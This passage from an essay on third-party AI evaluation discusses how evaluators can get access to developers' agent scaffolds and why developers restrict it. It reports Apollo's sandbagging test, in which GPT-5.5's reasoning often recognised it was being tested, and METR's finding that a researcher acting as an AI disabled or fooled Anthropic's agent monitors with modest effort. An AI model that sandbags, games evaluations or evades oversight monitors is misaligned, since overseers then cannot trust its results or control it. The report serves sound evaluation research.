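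The scaffold may matter less for safety scores than for capability scores. Starace cites a study by Gringras that tested six leading models in four configurations and collected 62,808 results. The scaffold had only a small effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. It isn't clear that this holds for agents working for hours on their own. OpenAI's playbook leaves the question open, but notes that a scaffold may also change what the model does wrong if it lets the model work for longer.

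Long tasks are also harder to interpret if researchers can't read what the model carries from one step to the next. ARC Prize, for example, could pass Astra's reasoning back to the model but not read it. When Apollo Research evaluated GPT-5.5, it told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, then checked whether it would answer badly on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this and trusted the result too much.

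OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, however, METR could see the reasoning only through a connection without zero data retention, so OpenAI didn't promise to discard METR's test data. Under those terms, an evaluator with secret tasks has to choose between protecting them and understanding the results. METR read or scanned the reasoning in 81 runs, only 31 of which came from its main set of tasks, and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. Researchers without such an agreement usually have to infer why an agent behaved as it did from its actions and visible messages.

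### Four ways to give evaluators the scaffold

The simplest way to give evaluators access is to let them run a closed copy of the scaffold in their own test environment, which doesn't require the source code. METR did this with Claude Code and Codex using inspect_swe, software that runs both scaffolds within Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AISI. The evaluator controls the scoring and the computer the agent works on, and can keep an old version of the scaffold for later comparison.

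A working copy of a scaffold may still perform poorly. METR had to add messages about the remaining token budget and make the software retry requests that timed out. It thought that further small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might improve performance moderately. Some low scores came from scoring code that rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs, but it found the faults only because it inspected tasks where the native scaffold did much worse than METR's own. An evaluator with no scaffold of its own to compare against could easily have missed them.

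If the scaffold can't leave the developer's servers, the evaluator can send tasks to it and receive full logs. For research, those logs need to include the exact text the model received at each step, which a customer's event history may leave out. The developer also sees the test tasks. The EU Code forbids companies from storing or analysing an external test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission, so a company that follows it would need to change a hosted service that normally records every session. The evaluator would still have to trust that the scaffold it tested is the one customers or staff use.

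A third possibility is to let a reviewer read the scaffold's source code under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could find stored answers, instructions that apply only during tests, or a feature that the evaluator's scaffold lacks. Such findings would help explain a test result, but nobody can work out from the code alone how many attacks a model would complete.

Evaluators can also work inside the company, where they could run even a scaffold that the developer would never send out. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that the company uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.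 An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the public product. The project shows that a leading developer will sometimes give an outsider this kind of access, but it didn't measure how much an internal scaffold adds to a model.

| Option | Can the evaluator measure what the scaffold adds? | What the developer reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed copy in the evaluator's environment | Yes | The program, and usually its prompts | Faults in connecting it to the tests |
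| Server-side runs with full logs | Yes | The text sent to the model | The developer sees the tasks and controls the version |
| Confidential source review | No | The code, to a few people | No measurement, and limits on publication |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, if allowed to run tests | Potentially everything, to a few people | Few evaluators can do it, and the company sets the terms |

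Developers have little reason to refuse the first option for a scaffold that customers already install, because evaluators would learn nothing that a determined customer couldn't. An internal scaffold is more sensitive, so the last option suits it better. A company could combine that option with a source review, so that the people who measure an unexpected gain can also find out what caused it.

### Why developers restrict access

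Developers worry first about their intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues accept that a detailed description of a scaffold could expose valuable techniques and help attackers if it leaked. Even under a confidentiality agreement, an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry ideas, such as a method of compaction, from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Companies can give reviewers accounts that expire automatically, let them see only what their work requires, record which files they open, or have them read documents in a supervised room. AI developers could share details of a scaffold through a server that cuts off access after an agreed period. These measures reduce the risk of a leak more than the risk that a reviewer remembers something useful. Letting evaluators run the scaffold without seeing its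 code avoids much of the second risk.

More advanced methods, using cryptography or protected hardware, could let evaluators test a system without seeing its contents. Charnock and colleagues think these methods probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale. One kind, for example, still needs every party to be online at the same time.

Staff time is another obstacle, especially just before a release. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and investigate faults, and the engineers who know the scaffold best are probably busy finishing the product. A single contact person and standard terms would help. A longer test period may also delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the early results no longer apply. METR, for example, received two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days.

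Developers may also fear that special access for one organisation will lead others to ask for it. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, thought this was a good reason for METR to keep quiet about any special access, because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill and should make granting access as little trouble as possible. Another objected that a company can easily refuse or ignore such requests. They were discussing models without certain safeguards, but the argument applies equally to scaffolds. The objection to secrecy seems right to me, because readers can't judge a reassuring result unless they know what the evaluator had access to.

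The post itself suggests that missing scaffolds probably won't hold outsiders back much. It lists five ways outsiders could end up with worse access than a developer's staff. It ranks models that the developer never releases, or releases months late, as the most severe, and elicitation techniques, including scaffolding and fine-tuning, as the least. It argues that a developer will already have tuned its internal models well for its own work, and that most of the benefit should carry over to other people's tasks.

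This is plausible for the post's main subject, outsiders who use AI to speed up their own research. A slightly worse agent slows them down somewhat. But when a model is close to a danger threshold, a difference of a few points can change an evaluator's conclusion. Even so, several commenters had more immediate complaints than missing scaffolds. One reported that safeguards against cyber misuse had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and another argued that people who study models especially need to be able to fine-tune them and access their internals.
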